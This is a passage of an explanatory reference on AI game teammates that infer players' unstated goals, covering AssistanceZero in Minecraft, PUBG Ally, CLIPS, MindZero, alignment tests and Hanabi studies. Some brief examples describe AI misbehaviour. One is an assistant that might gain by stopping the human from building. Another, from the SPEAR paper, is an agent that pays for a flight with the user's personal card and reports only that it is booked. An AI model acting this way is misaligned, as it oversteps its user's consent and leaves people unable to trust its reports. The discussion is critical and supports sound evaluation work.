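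The reward depends on the edit distance D(s, θ), which is the smallest number of blocks that the partners would have to place or break to turn the current grid s into the goal θ. Writing s′ for the grid after their actions, the reward should be

R = D(s, θ) − D(s′, θ)

If a correct block reduces the distance from 100 to 99, the reward is +1. The paper's formula reverses the two distances, so it would give −1 for the same block. That contradicts the accompanying text, in which a correct action earns +1 and an incorrect one −1.

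Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that improves a policy by trial and error. An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but learned to build almost nothing when the plan was hidden. If a block has a probability p of being correct, the average reward for placing it is 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. An untrained assistant is usually wrong, so the easiest thing for it to learn in early games is not to place blocks. The human's actions also affect the shared reward, which makes it harder to learn which of the assistant's actions helped.

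With the standard shared reward, the best PPO version in the main comparison built about 2 per cent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues raised this to 7 per cent by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and adding a training signal for correct blocks. They warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it could gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

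AssistanceZero, the method they developed instead, learns to predict the goal separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AssistanceZero's network reads the history of the game and has four outputs, called heads:

- The policy head suggests actions for the assistant.
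- The value head estimates how much reward is still to come.
- The reward-parameter head gives the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house.
- The human-action head predicts what the human will do next.

The reward-parameter head makes the 10^400 possible houses manageable. For each of the 1,100 spaces in the grid, the assistant keeps ten probabilities, one for each block type (counting air). These are enough to score a single block, but they can't record that blocks in two different spaces belong together. The network has to infer such patterns from the history and adjust the probabilities as the human builds.

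To choose an action, the program searches through simulated continuations of the game. It picks an assistant action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, then draws a human action from the human-action head's predictions. It updates the grid and averages the reward over the blocks that the house might contain. It repeats these steps until it reaches a position it hasn't searched before, where the value head estimates the remaining reward. The program uses the results to update the scores of the actions that led there. Actions that do well get more simulations, and the assistant favours the actions that the search visited most.

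During training, the program plays many games with a simulated human. It trains the policy head to match the search's choices and the value head to match the reward that followed. It also records the true house and the human's actual moves, so it can check the other two heads against them. The improved network then guides the next round of games.

With the simulated human used for the PPO tests, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27 per cent of the house. After training, it did just as well when it followed the policy head without search. A version whose network had no memory of earlier turns didn't help, which makes sense because the clues to what the human is building are spread across their past actions.

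### Which human model?

An assistant trained this way needs a simulated human to practise with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two learned to build houses by maximising reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three learned to imitate people, one from records of people playing alone, one from records of people playing with a human assistant, and one from both. The last three each combined one of these imitators with a search for rewarding actions, a method called piKL.

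The table shows the two reward-based models, plus the imitation and piKL models trained on all the records. A lower prediction error means the model gave higher probabilities to what people did.

| Human model | Prediction error for people playing alone | House finished after 5 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
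| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-based models built far too quickly and predicted people's actions poorly. The imitation model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind real people. The piKL model predicted actions almost as well and built at about the same pace as people.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall and the reward-based models the worst. They chose the piKL model trained on all the records for the remaining experiments. The poor results of the reward-based models are also a reason for caution in goal recognition, because many recognition methods assume a noisily rational player, which the PPO model approximates.

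In simulation, this human model working alone used 245 place and break actions and finished 90 per cent of the house. With the AssistanceZero assistant, it used 179 actions and 93 per cent of the house was finished, about 26 per cent of it built by the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant by imitation, first on 10,000 simulated building sessions and then on records of an expert human assistant. That assistant built 3 per cent of the house, and the human model still needed 241 actions. The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero, because it had practised with the same human model used in the test.

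### The study with real players

In the human study, sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with the imitation-trained assistant, once with the AssistanceZero assistant and once with an expert human player. The order of these four rounds varied between participants to balance the effect of practice. The participants could see the plan but the assistants couldn't, and nobody told the participants which assistant they had.

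Participants gave the AssistanceZero assistant an average helpfulness rating of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. The assistant was therefore useful to people it had never practised with, though the expert was clearly better. The imitation-trained assistant's low rating is limited evidence against imitation in general, because its records of expert help came from only nine sessions.

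Participants were impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and broke the others. Nobody had programmed a rule for this. A player is much more likely to break a block from the top of a wall if the wall should be lower, and the network had learned from the houses in training which other blocks would then be wrong too. The player corrected several mistakes with one action, which makes it more worthwhile for an agent to act before asking. This assistant couldn't ask, because the game's actions don't include messages.

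The experiment leaves out much of what makes it hard to do what players want. Each participant's goal was a blueprint that stayed the same throughout and was shown in the game as see-through blocks. It specified every block, so the assistant had to infer a hidden plan but not conditions the player had never put into words. The reward also covers only the finished house. If a player wanted to build the roof herself, the assistant would still be rewarded for building it for her.

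The human model is also based on only 18 sessions played by five people, four of whom had played *Minecraft* before. The study participants' results suggest that it worked for other people too, but its data included no examples of people designing a house as they built it or changing their minds about one. If a player decided halfway through that she wanted lower walls and started breaking blocks, the assistant might respond well by treating this as a correction. It might also rebuild what she had just removed, because the house the human wanted never changed during its training.

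## What do spoken commands and language models add?

The house-building assistant could learn what the player wanted only from the blocks she placed and broke. Being able to say "lower walls" would have saved them both some work. A few earlier games took voice commands, but Computer Weekly's *In video games of the future, your AI teammates will actually listen* (2026) points out that players had to memorise set phrases. Language models let players give commands in their own words.

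Spoken commands still leave a lot unstated. When a player in a shooting game says "cover me", her AI partner knows that she wants protection immediately, so it can stop collecting equipment. It doesn't know where she is about to go, for how long, or which enemies worry her. If she is crouching beside a fallen friend, she probably means to revive him, and the partner should watch the nearest approach. If she is at the edge of a field, she is probably about to run across it, and the partner should watch the far side. If she said a minute ago that nobody should fire first, she may want the partner to keep watch more than to shoot. To work out which she means, the partner needs her position, the enemies' positions and the earlier conversation.

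### PUBG Ally

Krafton, the company behind the shooter *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, ran a public beta of PUBG Ally from 17 to 30 June 2026. In PUBG Ally, one player fights alongside an AI-controlled partner that listens to them. NVIDIA, which supplied the speech recogniser and the language model, published an interview in which two Krafton staff explain how PUBG Ally works.

When the player speaks, the recogniser turns her words into text. A language model with 2 billion parameters, small enough to run on the player's graphics card alongside the game, then chooses a response. Krafton also tried larger models in the cloud, but they often answered too slowly for live play. The model gets information about the match from "observation tools", which each return a short description of one part of it, such as Ally's own health and ammunition, the teammate, nearby items or the fighting. It outputs text,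 which another program reads aloud, and actions, which go to a behaviour tree.

A behaviour tree is a branching set of rules that the game runs through many times a second. It moves the character, aims and returns fire without waiting for the language model, which handles slower work such as interpreting requests. Because the tree doesn't wait, a spoken condition such as "don't fire first" has to reach it before an enemy comes into view. The Krafton staff say they put a lot of effort into the boundary between the two layers, but they don't explain how a spoken condition would restrain the tree's automatic actions.

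Krafton also narrowed the problem by limiting Ally to one map, Sanhok, one mode and a fixed list of items. Krafton wrote a specification of this setting, had a larger language model answer questions from it, and trained the small model to imitate the answers. The training also taught the small model to check its tools again instead of relying on what it had seen earlier. It is unknown how well the method would work on a larger map or in a full squad.

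Ally stores a profile of the player between matches, including preferred weapons and landing spots. One playtester asked it to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, and from the next match onward it found one without being asked. The playtester seems to have liked this, but the program had turned an instruction given in one match into a lasting preference. Someone who wanted the rifle only because she had already found ammunition for it would keep receiving it in later matches, whether or not she had the ammunition.

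Krafton says it refined Ally with feedback from more than a thousand players, and that players valued its quick responses, but it gives no figures for how often Ally did what a player meant. On 14 July, after the beta, the head of Krafton's AI research for games told reporters that players dislike bots that play too well, and that the aim is a humanlike partner people want to play with. *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"* (곽, 2026), a Korean news report on the event, gives no player data either. *From NPCs to Teammates* (AI and Games Conference, 2026) lists a 10 November talk by Krafton's Hyunseung Kim on lessons from testing with real players and from the live release. The talk may provide more information.

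PCGamesN's *PUBG's new AI teammate is somehow more useless than my friends*, an outside account, describes a bad session with Ella, the character in the beta. Ella marked an enemy more than 200 metres away, but when the reviewer asked it to attack, it replied that no enemies were in sight. Later it reported that a supply crate was gone, but the reviewer found the crate intact. Ella's information about the match was wrong, out of date or inconsistent, and the player's words don't seem to have caused either error. Krafton, however, says that Ally's factual claims come from values it has just read from the game. Marking an enemy and having one "in sight" may depend on different tools. One session can't show how common such errors were.

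### Ubisoft's Teammates

Ubisoft has built a similar prototype, Teammates, in which the player leads AI-controlled soldiers in a first-person shooter. In an example from Computer Weekly, the player tells a soldier to take cover behind a car and wait for her order to shoot the closest enemy. The soldier can find the car and interpret the instruction to wait. But "closest" could mean closest to the soldier or to the player, and a different enemy may be closest by the time she gives the order to shoot.

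Ubisoft describes the situation to its language model in prompts of more than 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), whereas Krafton's model selects which facts to fetch. Longer prompts take longer to process, and Ubisoft's engineers shortened theirs by 30 per cent. Fetching facts one at a time is quicker, but if the model doesn't check for enemies, it will lack that information when the player says "cover me".

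Most of the engineering work that Ubisoft has described aimed to make its soldiers respond faster. Early versions took more than three seconds. The team switched to faster models and let a soldier start moving as soon as the language model had produced its first usable instruction, which helped cut the delay before the soldier reacts to 1.5 seconds, according to Ubisoft. Ubisoft and Krafton have both described how their systems work, but neither has reported a test of whether the characters do what the player had in mind.

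### Treating a sentence as evidence

An agent can combine words with context by treating a sentence as evidence, just as earlier methods treat a step. Suppose the shepherd has walked down the corridor past the opening to ghost C, so the dog believes she wants A with probability 0.47, B with 0.47 and C with 0.05. She then shouts "take the far door!", which she would be eight times as likely to shout if she wanted A or C as if she wanted B. The shout alone would leave A and C tied at 0.47 each, but combined with her steps it raises A to 0.81.

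Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, developed this idea into a program called CLIPS. They assume that the human makes a plan for both partners, carries out her own part, and sometimes mentions a piece of the plan aloud. Leaving out terms that are the same for every goal, the program's belief in a goal g and a joint plan π is

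P(g, π | what she did and said) ∝ P(g) × P(π | g) × Π P(aₜ | sₜ, π) × P(uₜ | sₜ, π)

The product runs over the turns. On turn t, sₜ is the state of the game, aₜ is the human's action and uₜ is what she says. On turns when she says nothing, the last term drops out. When she does speak, the program calculates that term as

P(u | s, π) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | s, π)

Here c is a command in a formal notation, such as "hand me key 2, which is red". To find the commands she might give, the program follows the plan a few steps ahead, picks out the important actions, and assumes that she mentions a few of them at random. The language model supplies only P(u | c), the probability that someone with that command in mind would phrase it in those words, and the planner handles everything else.

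In one example, the human says "Can you pass me the red key?" in a maze that contains several red keys. A program that took the sentence literally could pick up any of them. CLIPS also uses her movements, which suggest that she wants one particular gem, and fetches the key needed in the best joint plan for reaching it. In another example, the human puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to work out how many to bring.

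Because the plan covers both partners, the program could count the assistant's own actions as evidence of the human's goal. If the assistant has stood still so far, for example, the program would infer that the human wants something she can get without help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the belief about her goal only on what she does and says, though the assistant's actions still change the state of the game.

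CLIPS was tested in a maze of doors, keys and four gems, and in a simulated home with 6 to 12 possible household tasks. It was significantly more accurate and more helpful than inverse planning from actions alone, a language model that followed instructions literally, and GPT-4V, a model that handles both text and images. Its inferences and choices of help were also close to those of human raters. But CLIPS had advantages that a game agent may lack, including an exact description of the rules and a short, complete list of goals.

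CLIPS chooses its actions by the same kind of rule as the ghost-hunting dog, so that rule would assign no value to asking "Which key?" CLIPS also assumes that the human keeps one goal. Speech could be especially useful when the goal changes. Suppose the dog uses CAPIR's switching matrix and its belief in A has reached 0.88. If the shepherd shouts "leave it, get the one by the gate!", and that sentence is fifty times as likely if she now wants B, the dog's belief in B rises from 0.06 to 0.89. From her steps alone, the dog would have needed two turns to reach 0.60.

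### Can a language model fill in the gaps by itself?

CLIPS needs a planner and a formal description of the game. A language model that could infer the missing part of an instruction on its own would be much easier to add to a new game. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, tested whether a language model can do this, using 20 scenarios set in mazes adapted from earlier tests of CLIPS. In each, a simulated human walks some way towards a gem behind locked doors and gives an instruction. The language model has to work out which gem the human wants and list the steps for getting it. Eight of the instructions were clear, six left out something necessary, and six were ambiguous.

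Three language models attempted every scenario with each of two prompts. The short prompt explained the game and included two solved problems. The long one had seven solved examples with the reasoning written out, and extra rules, including one to infer the gem from the human's movements, the instruction and the layout. For comparison, 52 students did ten scenarios each, with the same information as in the short prompt.

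| | Correct intent, short prompt | Correct intent, long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |
| Students | 80% | – |

Saad and colleagues conclude that the two stronger models can match people, but the models' scores did so only with the long prompt, which included examples the students never saw. Given the same information as the students, GPT-4o scored significantly worse than they did, and DeepSeek-R1 scored worse by a margin that just missed significance. The test was also small. Each model answered each scenario once per prompt, so a single answer changes a score by five percentage points, and of the three improvements only GPT-4o's was statistically significant. All three models are now more than a year old, so the table is a better guide to how much prompts can matter than to what current models can do.

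In their mistakes, the models carried out the instruction but missed the human's goal. One human, standing beside a red door, asks for "a red key for this door", but there are two red doors between her and the gem, so she needs two keys. DeepSeek-R1 brought only one with either prompt, and wrongly claimed that walls blocked the way to the other key. With the short prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 often treated a request to unlock one door as the whole job, although another locked door stood between the human and the gem.

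People made such mistakes too. In the hardest scenario, the human asks for "the red key" while walking towards a blue one. One red key is within reach and the other is behind a blue door. She means to fetch the blue key herself and wants the red key within reach, but only 56 per cent of the students worked this out. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both did when given the long prompt.

The models also had to classify each instruction as clear or unclear. With the short prompt, GPT-4o labeled all 20 unclear. With the long prompt, it still labeled five of the eight clear ones unclear. A teammate that asked for clarification whenever the model labeled an instruction unclear would interrupt the player far too often.

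### Updating the guess at every step

In those scenarios, the models inferred the goal once, after the human had spoken. But a teammate has to keep inferring it during play. *MindZero* describes a way to train a small language model to do this without labelled goals.

At each step, the model reads what the person has done so far and writes down several guesses m about her goal, each with a probability q. Training rewards it with

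R = Σ q × ln( P(actions | m) × P(m) ) − Σ q × ln q

The first sum is high when the guesses are plausible in advance and make the person's actions likely. A planner estimates how likely the actions are under each guess in a grid world, and a much larger language model does this in a simulated home. The second part rewards the model for spreading its probability over several guesses.

Suppose two guesses are equally plausible in advance, and the person's actions have a probability of 0.6 under one and 0.2 under the other. Leaving out P(m), which is the same for both, the model scores −0.51 if it puts all its belief on the likelier guess, −0.37 if it splits its belief evenly, and −0.22 if it gives them 0.75 and 0.25. The last split is the best possible and matches Bayes' rule. Without the second part of the reward, the model would do best by putting all its belief on the likelier guess. Training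 therefore pushes the model towards Bayesian beliefs, which it can then produce without running a planner during play.

In the tests, a helper used these guesses to assist someone with a task. The tests measured speedup, which is the time the person takes alone divided by the time with help, minus one. If a task takes 60 seconds alone and 50 with help, the speedup is 20 per cent.

| Source of the guesses | Grid world, simulated person | Home, simulated person | Home, real people |
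|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| The same model after training | 23.0% | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% | 23.4% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash were no help in the grid world because their guesses kept changing. The helper set off for one block, then turned around for another, and the task ended before it picked anything up. A helper can therefore waste all its time even if each guess looks reasonable when made. Most of the untrained models also guessed accurately only near the end of the task.

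However, the grid-world comparison is somewhat unfair. Only the trained model's prompt included the fact that the person always goes for the nearer block first. The large models also had to answer without their slower reasoning mode, because the helper needed guesses in real time.

The results from the home are easier to trust, partly because 12 people also took part, each completing four tasks. For them, the trained model was about as useful as Gemini-3-Flash. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but 12 people are too few to show that the models are equally good.

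Further tests in the simulated home support keeping several guesses. The speedup fell from 19.1 to 10.3 per cent when the model gave only its single best guess, and to 5.2 per cent when training no longer rewarded it for spreading its belief across several guesses.

Language models can also help when nobody has listed the possible goals. In the home, the model proposed ten goals at each step, such as setting the table with a certain number of plates and glasses. It still had to build them from five types of task and eleven types of object. The person also kept to one task throughout, so the tests don't show whether the model would detect a change of mind.

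### Is it better to keep an explicit estimate of the goal?

Krafton describes Ally as storing recent speech, recent events and a profile of the player, but doesn't mention it assigning probabilities to what she might be trying to do now. A language model might infer her goal well enough from such a record each time it needs to act, without keeping such probabilities. The *MindZero* experiments didn't test this, because every helper in them worked from explicit guesses. They show that good guesses help more than poor ones, and that several guesses help more than one.

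*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) makes the direct comparison in a pilot with five graduate students. Each student worked with a robot arm to build a structure from nine coloured pieces. The student had a picture of how it should look from one side, and the robot had a picture from another side. Neither could see the other's picture, but they could talk to each other.

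One version of the robot kept a probability for each of four pictures that the student might have. For each picture, a language model predicted what a person with that picture would do and compared the prediction with what the student had done. A second version used the same language model to plan and talk but kept no such estimate. A third followed a policy trained by playing with a copy of itself. Every student worked with all three versions, in random order.

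| Version of the robot | Average steps | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal estimate | 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal estimate | 6.4 | 81.1 |
| Policy learned with a copy of itself | 10.2 | 57.1 |

All five students finished the game with both language-model versions. Four gave up on the third version in frustration, although two copies of it had finished every simulated game in an average of five steps. Like the building assistants that trained with unrealistic human models, the third version had learned to work with a partner that didn't behave like a person.

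The two language-model versions differ by only six steps in total across all five students. One awkward session could produce that difference, and Mangalindan and colleagues report no significance test. The robot also updated its estimate only twice per task, and the student's true picture was always among the four candidates. However, the average probability of the true picture rose with each update.

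CLIPS's lead over GPT-4V also suggests that estimating the goal helps, but CLIPS had a planner and exact rules too, which may explain part of the lead. The improvement from Saad and colleagues' long prompt may be further evidence, since one of its added rules was to infer the gem before acting, but the prompt also changed several other things.

I think an explicit estimate of what the player wants probably helps when the right action depends on something several steps ahead, such as a second locked door that the player hasn't mentioned. It should help much less with "pass me that rifle", where the words and the scene make the meaning nearly clear. The estimate also has to be stable and allow for uncertainty. In the simulated home, a helper that picked goals at random made the person slightly slower than having no help.

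An explicit estimate is also useful in practice because the player can correct it. If Ally kept an estimate that the player was 70 per cent likely to cross the field next, it could say "Watching the far side", and she could answer "No, behind us". A model that keeps no estimate can still state a plan and accept the correction, but it may not apply the correction to its next decision because it has no stored belief to change.

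## How can anyone check that an agent did what the player wanted?

When an AI teammate says "Watching the far side", the player can tell at once whether it has understood her. To measure how often it understands players in general, a developer has to compare its actions with what each player wanted at each moment, which usually nobody has recorded. Asking players later may not help, because what they want may have changed by then.

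A tester can't work out what a player wanted from her moves alone, because many goals fit the same moves. Using the agent's own model of human behavior to infer the goal makes the check circular. If the player misses a turning and the model wrongly infers that she changed her target, the tester will make the same mistake as the agent and score the agent's behavior as correct.

### A driver's test for agents

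Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set aside the problem of finding the standard. They start with a person who knows her own reward function, and ask how few questions she needs to put to an agent to find out whether it serves that function. They compare this to a driver's test, a short exam that works for any candidate. An agent's policy π′ is "ε-value aligned" with her reward function R if, in every state s,

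V*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε

Measured by R, V*(s) is the most long-run reward any policy could collect from s, and V^π′(s) is what the agent's policy collects. The agent only has to come within ε of V*(s), wherever it starts, and the alignment is exact if ε is zero. It doesn't have to copy the player or share her reward function.

The tester chooses limits on the chance that a misaligned agent passes and the chance that an aligned one fails, and the shortest useful test also has to stay within both.

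Brown and colleagues prove that a short test can establish exact alignment under three conditions. The agent must always choose the best actions for some reward function. That function and the player's must both be weighted sums of the same known features, such as "ghost killed" or "turn used". The tester must also be able to ask the agent about more than its actions, such as its weights, its reward in particular states, its long-run values, or which of two recorded courses of play it prefers.

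One example is a small island on a grid. The tester's reward function gives 50 points for reaching a green square and takes away 1 for each white square and 50 for each blue square, which is water. Two comparisons are enough to test any agent that meets the conditions. The agent has to prefer reaching the green square to wandering over more white squares, and it has to prefer white squares to water. Each correct answer rules out a range of possible weights. Any weights consistent with both answers lead to behaviour that is also best for the tester, though they may be quite different from hers.

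Most game agents would not meet these conditions. A behaviour tree has no reward function for a tester to ask about. A tester can ask a language-model teammate which of two plans it prefers, but the guarantee holds only if its actions follow the same preferences as its answers.

Brown and colleagues show that a tester who can only watch the agent act cannot establish exact alignment from any finite number of observations. An agent that acts partly at random may happen to choose well every time the tester is watching. For example, an agent that makes the wrong choice at some junction one time in twenty has a 36 per cent chance of making no mistakes there in twenty observations. More observations reduce that chance but never remove it, so the tester has to settle for a stated level of confidence.

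### When people can't write down what they want

Players don't have a written reward function, but they can often say which of two outcomes they prefer. Brown and colleagues tried to build a test from such comparisons in a driving simulator. A program showed pairs of short drives, collected a preference for each pair, and used the answers to estimate how much weight the person put on each feature. It then dropped redundant comparisons and those where the two drives were too close in value to matter, and kept the rest as the test.

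With simulated people, the best tests sorted agents into aligned and misaligned without error. Collecting more than about 50 preferences improved accuracy very little, and one of the error-free tests used only six of the program's 100 initial questions. In a small pilot, a test built from real people's preferences was right 72 per cent of the time. The simulated people answered from a fixed reward function built from the program's own features. Real people's preferences may not stay fixed or depend only on those features, and the pilot is too small to show which difference mattered more.

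Unlike someone testing a car, a game developer can build whatever levels she likes. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can do this needs only two test environments to check an agent for every environment with the same states and reward function, even if the actions and their effects differ.

For example, suppose the rewards are scaled so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, and another state is worth 0.6. In the first environment, the agent can stay in that state for good or gamble, with a 55 per cent chance of the best state and a 45 per cent chance of the worst. An agent that values the state correctly will stay. In the second environment, the chance of the best state is 65 per cent, and the agent should gamble. An agent that stays in the first environment and gambles in the second must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65. The tester sets up the same pair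 of choices for every other state.

With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that is within 0.05 on every state never falls short by more than 1 out of a possible total of 10. However, each of the two "queries" requires the agent's whole policy, which includes its choice in about a million states for a maze of 100 squares with one ghost.

### Why a passed test expires

The two-environment test carries over to new levels, new moves and new rules of movement, but not to a new reward function. It therefore doesn't cover the case where the shepherd gives up on ghost A and goes after B, because that changes the reward function.

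In the earlier example, guarding the right exit was worth 0.73, guarding a wrong one 0.35 and standing at the crossroads 0.59. Suppose the tester accepts a shortfall of up to 0.15. While the shepherd wants A, a dog that guards the exit near A has no shortfall and passes. Once she wants B, the same dog in the same place falls short by 0.38 and fails. The first result was correct, but it applied only while she wanted A.

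The guarantee still fails even if we count the player's current goal as part of the state. The reward function then stays the same, and a change of goal is just another event in the game. But the agent can't see the goal, so it can't choose the best action in every state, as the proofs require. The comparison with V* also becomes unfair, because V* is what a helper could achieve if it always knew the goal, and even a perfect helper has to lose some reward while it finds out.

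A usable condition therefore has to follow the player's goal from turn to turn and allow time for the agent to notice a change. The following version is this reference's own extension and does not appear in Brown and colleagues' paper. On turn t, let sₜ be the state of the game, bₜ the agent's action, and gₜ what the player wants, including any conditions she has left unsaid. The agent's loss on that turn is

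Lₜ = max Q(sₜ, b; gₜ) − Q(sₜ, bₜ; gₜ)

where the maximum is over all the actions b open to the agent, and Q is the long-run value of an action to a player who wants gₜ. The agent meets the condition if Lₜ ≤ ε on every turn except the first k turns after a goal switch.

Suppose the shepherd takes five steps towards A and then turns to B, and the dog chooses each move before it sees hers. With CAPIR's switching matrix, the dog guards the wrong exit for one turn and then goes back to the crossroads, where its loss is 0.14. If the dog instead assumes that her goal never changes, it stays at the wrong exit for five turns. With ε at 0.15 and k at 1, only the dog with the switching matrix meets the condition.

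A dog that never left the crossroads would also pass with an ε of 0.15, so a tester should report the average loss as well. If the shepherd's first few steps after a switch suit both targets, no helper could detect the switch from her moves, so the k turns should start when her behaviour first reveals it. A skilled human partner who sees the same screen could show what value of k is reasonable.

The formula doesn't include a method for finding gₜ, so a tester needs a practical substitute for the player's intent. All the available substitutes can mislead.

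### Substitutes for the player's intent

The simplest way for a tester to know the player's goal is to assign it, as in the *Minecraft* study and the earliest *Crystal Island* study. But this leaves out the indecision, changes of mind and unstated conditions that make the problem hard. The player may also abandon the assigned goal without telling anyone, and the tester will then give the agent a lower score for doing what she now wants.

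Asking the player during the game gets closer to what she wants, but it also changes how she plays. A shepherd who has been wandering without a target may pick a ghost only because someone asked which one she is after. Her answers also cover only the moments when the tester asks. Gupta and colleagues allowed five questions per game, which still leaves long stretches when her plan could change and change back.

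If the tester waits until the end of a level to ask the player what she wanted, play isn't interrupted, but she has to rely on memory. She may forget a target she held for six turns, or describe a lucky kill as planned. A single answer for the whole level also can't show when the agent went wrong.

Other measures are based on the result rather than the player's goal. A popular one counts the actions an assistant saves the player, but it depends on an estimate of what she would have done alone. It can also score bad help as good. If an assistant builds a wall in the wrong place and the player leaves it there because removing it is too much trouble, the measure still counts the wall as work saved.

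Task success has a similar weakness. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a position paper on designing agents, describes a user who asks an agent to book a flight. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent pays with the user's personal card and reports only that the flight is booked. The task is complete, but the user never agreed to pay for it herself. Similarly, an AI teammate in a shooter might win a fight by using up grenades the player was saving for the next one.

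A developer could also treat a player's silence as approval, but Long and Chilton point out that repeatedly accepting a default strengthens it without showing that it still suits the user. PUBG Ally, for example, fetches a Beryl rifle in every match. A player who picks it up each time may still want it, or may just find it easier than looking for another.

### One level, several scores

Suppose the shepherd plays for 100 steps and goes after targets A, B, C, B and C in turn, for 20 steps each, so she switches goals four times. After each switch, the dog keeps working towards the old target for five steps, and it makes no other mistakes. It is therefore wrong on 20 of the 100 steps.

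| What the tester checks | Result |
|---|---|
| Every step, against her target at the time | 80% right |
| The ten steps after each switch | 50% right |
| The last step she spends on each target | 100% right |
| Every step, against her first target | 25% right |
| Whether the team wins the level | Possibly a win |

All five results describe the same play. A tester would get the third by asking the shepherd about her target just before each switch. It resembles the *Crystal Island* measure of accuracy just before each goal. A tester would get the fourth by assigning her A at the start and assuming that she kept to it. This gives the dog credit for steps 21 to 25, when it was still helping with A after she had moved on. The team may well win, because 200 of the level's 300 turns are left.

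Even the 80 per cent depends partly on how often the shepherd changes her target. The same dog would score 100 per cent with a shepherd who never changed it and 60 per cent with one who changed it eight times in 100 steps. Two agents' scores are therefore comparable only if their players switch equally often. A dog that made 20 isolated mistakes would also score 80 per cent, but it might feel quite different to play with because it would never chase the wrong ghost for five steps in a row.

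The mistakes come in four blocks, one per switch, so the level provides only four observations of how the dog handles a change of mind. The usual margin of error, about 8 percentage points either way, doesn't apply to this score because it assumes that the 100 steps are independent.

### A good score with an unpopular partner

Experiments with the card game *Hanabi* show that players' ratings of a teammate don't always match the team's results, even when everyone agrees on the goal. Asking players for ratings therefore doesn't fully solve these problems, though the player may be best placed to judge whether a teammate served her.

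In *Hanabi*, two or more players work together to lay cards in order by colour and number, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees her partner's cards but not her own, and can communicate only by spending one of a few hint tokens. A player therefore has to work out why her partner chose a particular hint, and trust her partner to do the same with her hints.

In 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games of Hanabi with each of two AI partners (*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*). SmartBot followed rules that a programmer had written. Other-Play had learned by reinforcement learning, with a method designed for cooperating with unfamiliar partners. The participants didn't know which was which.

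The researchers found no significant difference in score between the two partners (p = 0.709), but the study had too few participants to show that the partners were equally good. People clearly preferred SmartBot, rating it higher on nearly every question, including those about trust and teamwork. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, a news article about the study, people found the learned partner unpredictable and disliked playing with it even when the team scored well. Participants' ratings of how well the team was playing correlated only weakly with the score (correlations of about 0.28), and their ratings of how well the AI partner was playing did not correlate significantly with it.

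A later, larger experiment by the same group gives a better idea of how far scores and ratings diverge. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, analysed games by 241 people, who each played four games with each of two AI partners from a pool of eight. Participants then rated their partners on statements such as "The bot understands my intentions", and the researchers added six of the answers together to get a teamwork rating.

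The correlation between the team's score and this rating was 0.35. One of the eight partners chose its moves at random, so it scored badly and annoyed people. Without that partner, the correlation fell to 0.20, so the score accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. Participants earned an extra dollar for each point they averaged, which gave them a reason to care about the score.

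In the larger study, some of the partners that people rated highest had learned by reinforcement learning, so the smaller study's result doesn't mean that players simply prefer handwritten rules. Moves that looked senseless seem to have bothered players. Participants could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable, and they knew that pressing it would not affect the partner. In 43 per cent of the cases where they pressed it after the partner played a card, that card was already known to be unplayable.

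These players wanted a high score, but many apparently also wanted to be able to follow their partner's reasoning, which *Hanabi*'s scoring rules don't measure. Replacing the score with the rating would still be a mistake. A partner can make a strong move that looks like a blunder to a player who can't see far enough ahead, and an agent trained to earn high ratings would learn to avoid such moves. A rating also mixes whether the partner understood the player with how much the player likes the partner's style.

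Better questionnaires can separate some of these things. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two. One asks how cooperative the partner seemed during a single task, including whether it made its intentions clear and responded to direction, and the other asks whether the person felt part of a team. In three studies with 409 people in total, one of which used a cooperative card game, both questionnaires distinguished between better and worse partners. They also have versions for human partners, so a tester could compare an AI teammate with a person. But they are designed to measure how people experience cooperation, not its outcome, so a player who never noticed that the dog had been guarding the wrong exit could still give it the highest rating.

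### Playing like a person

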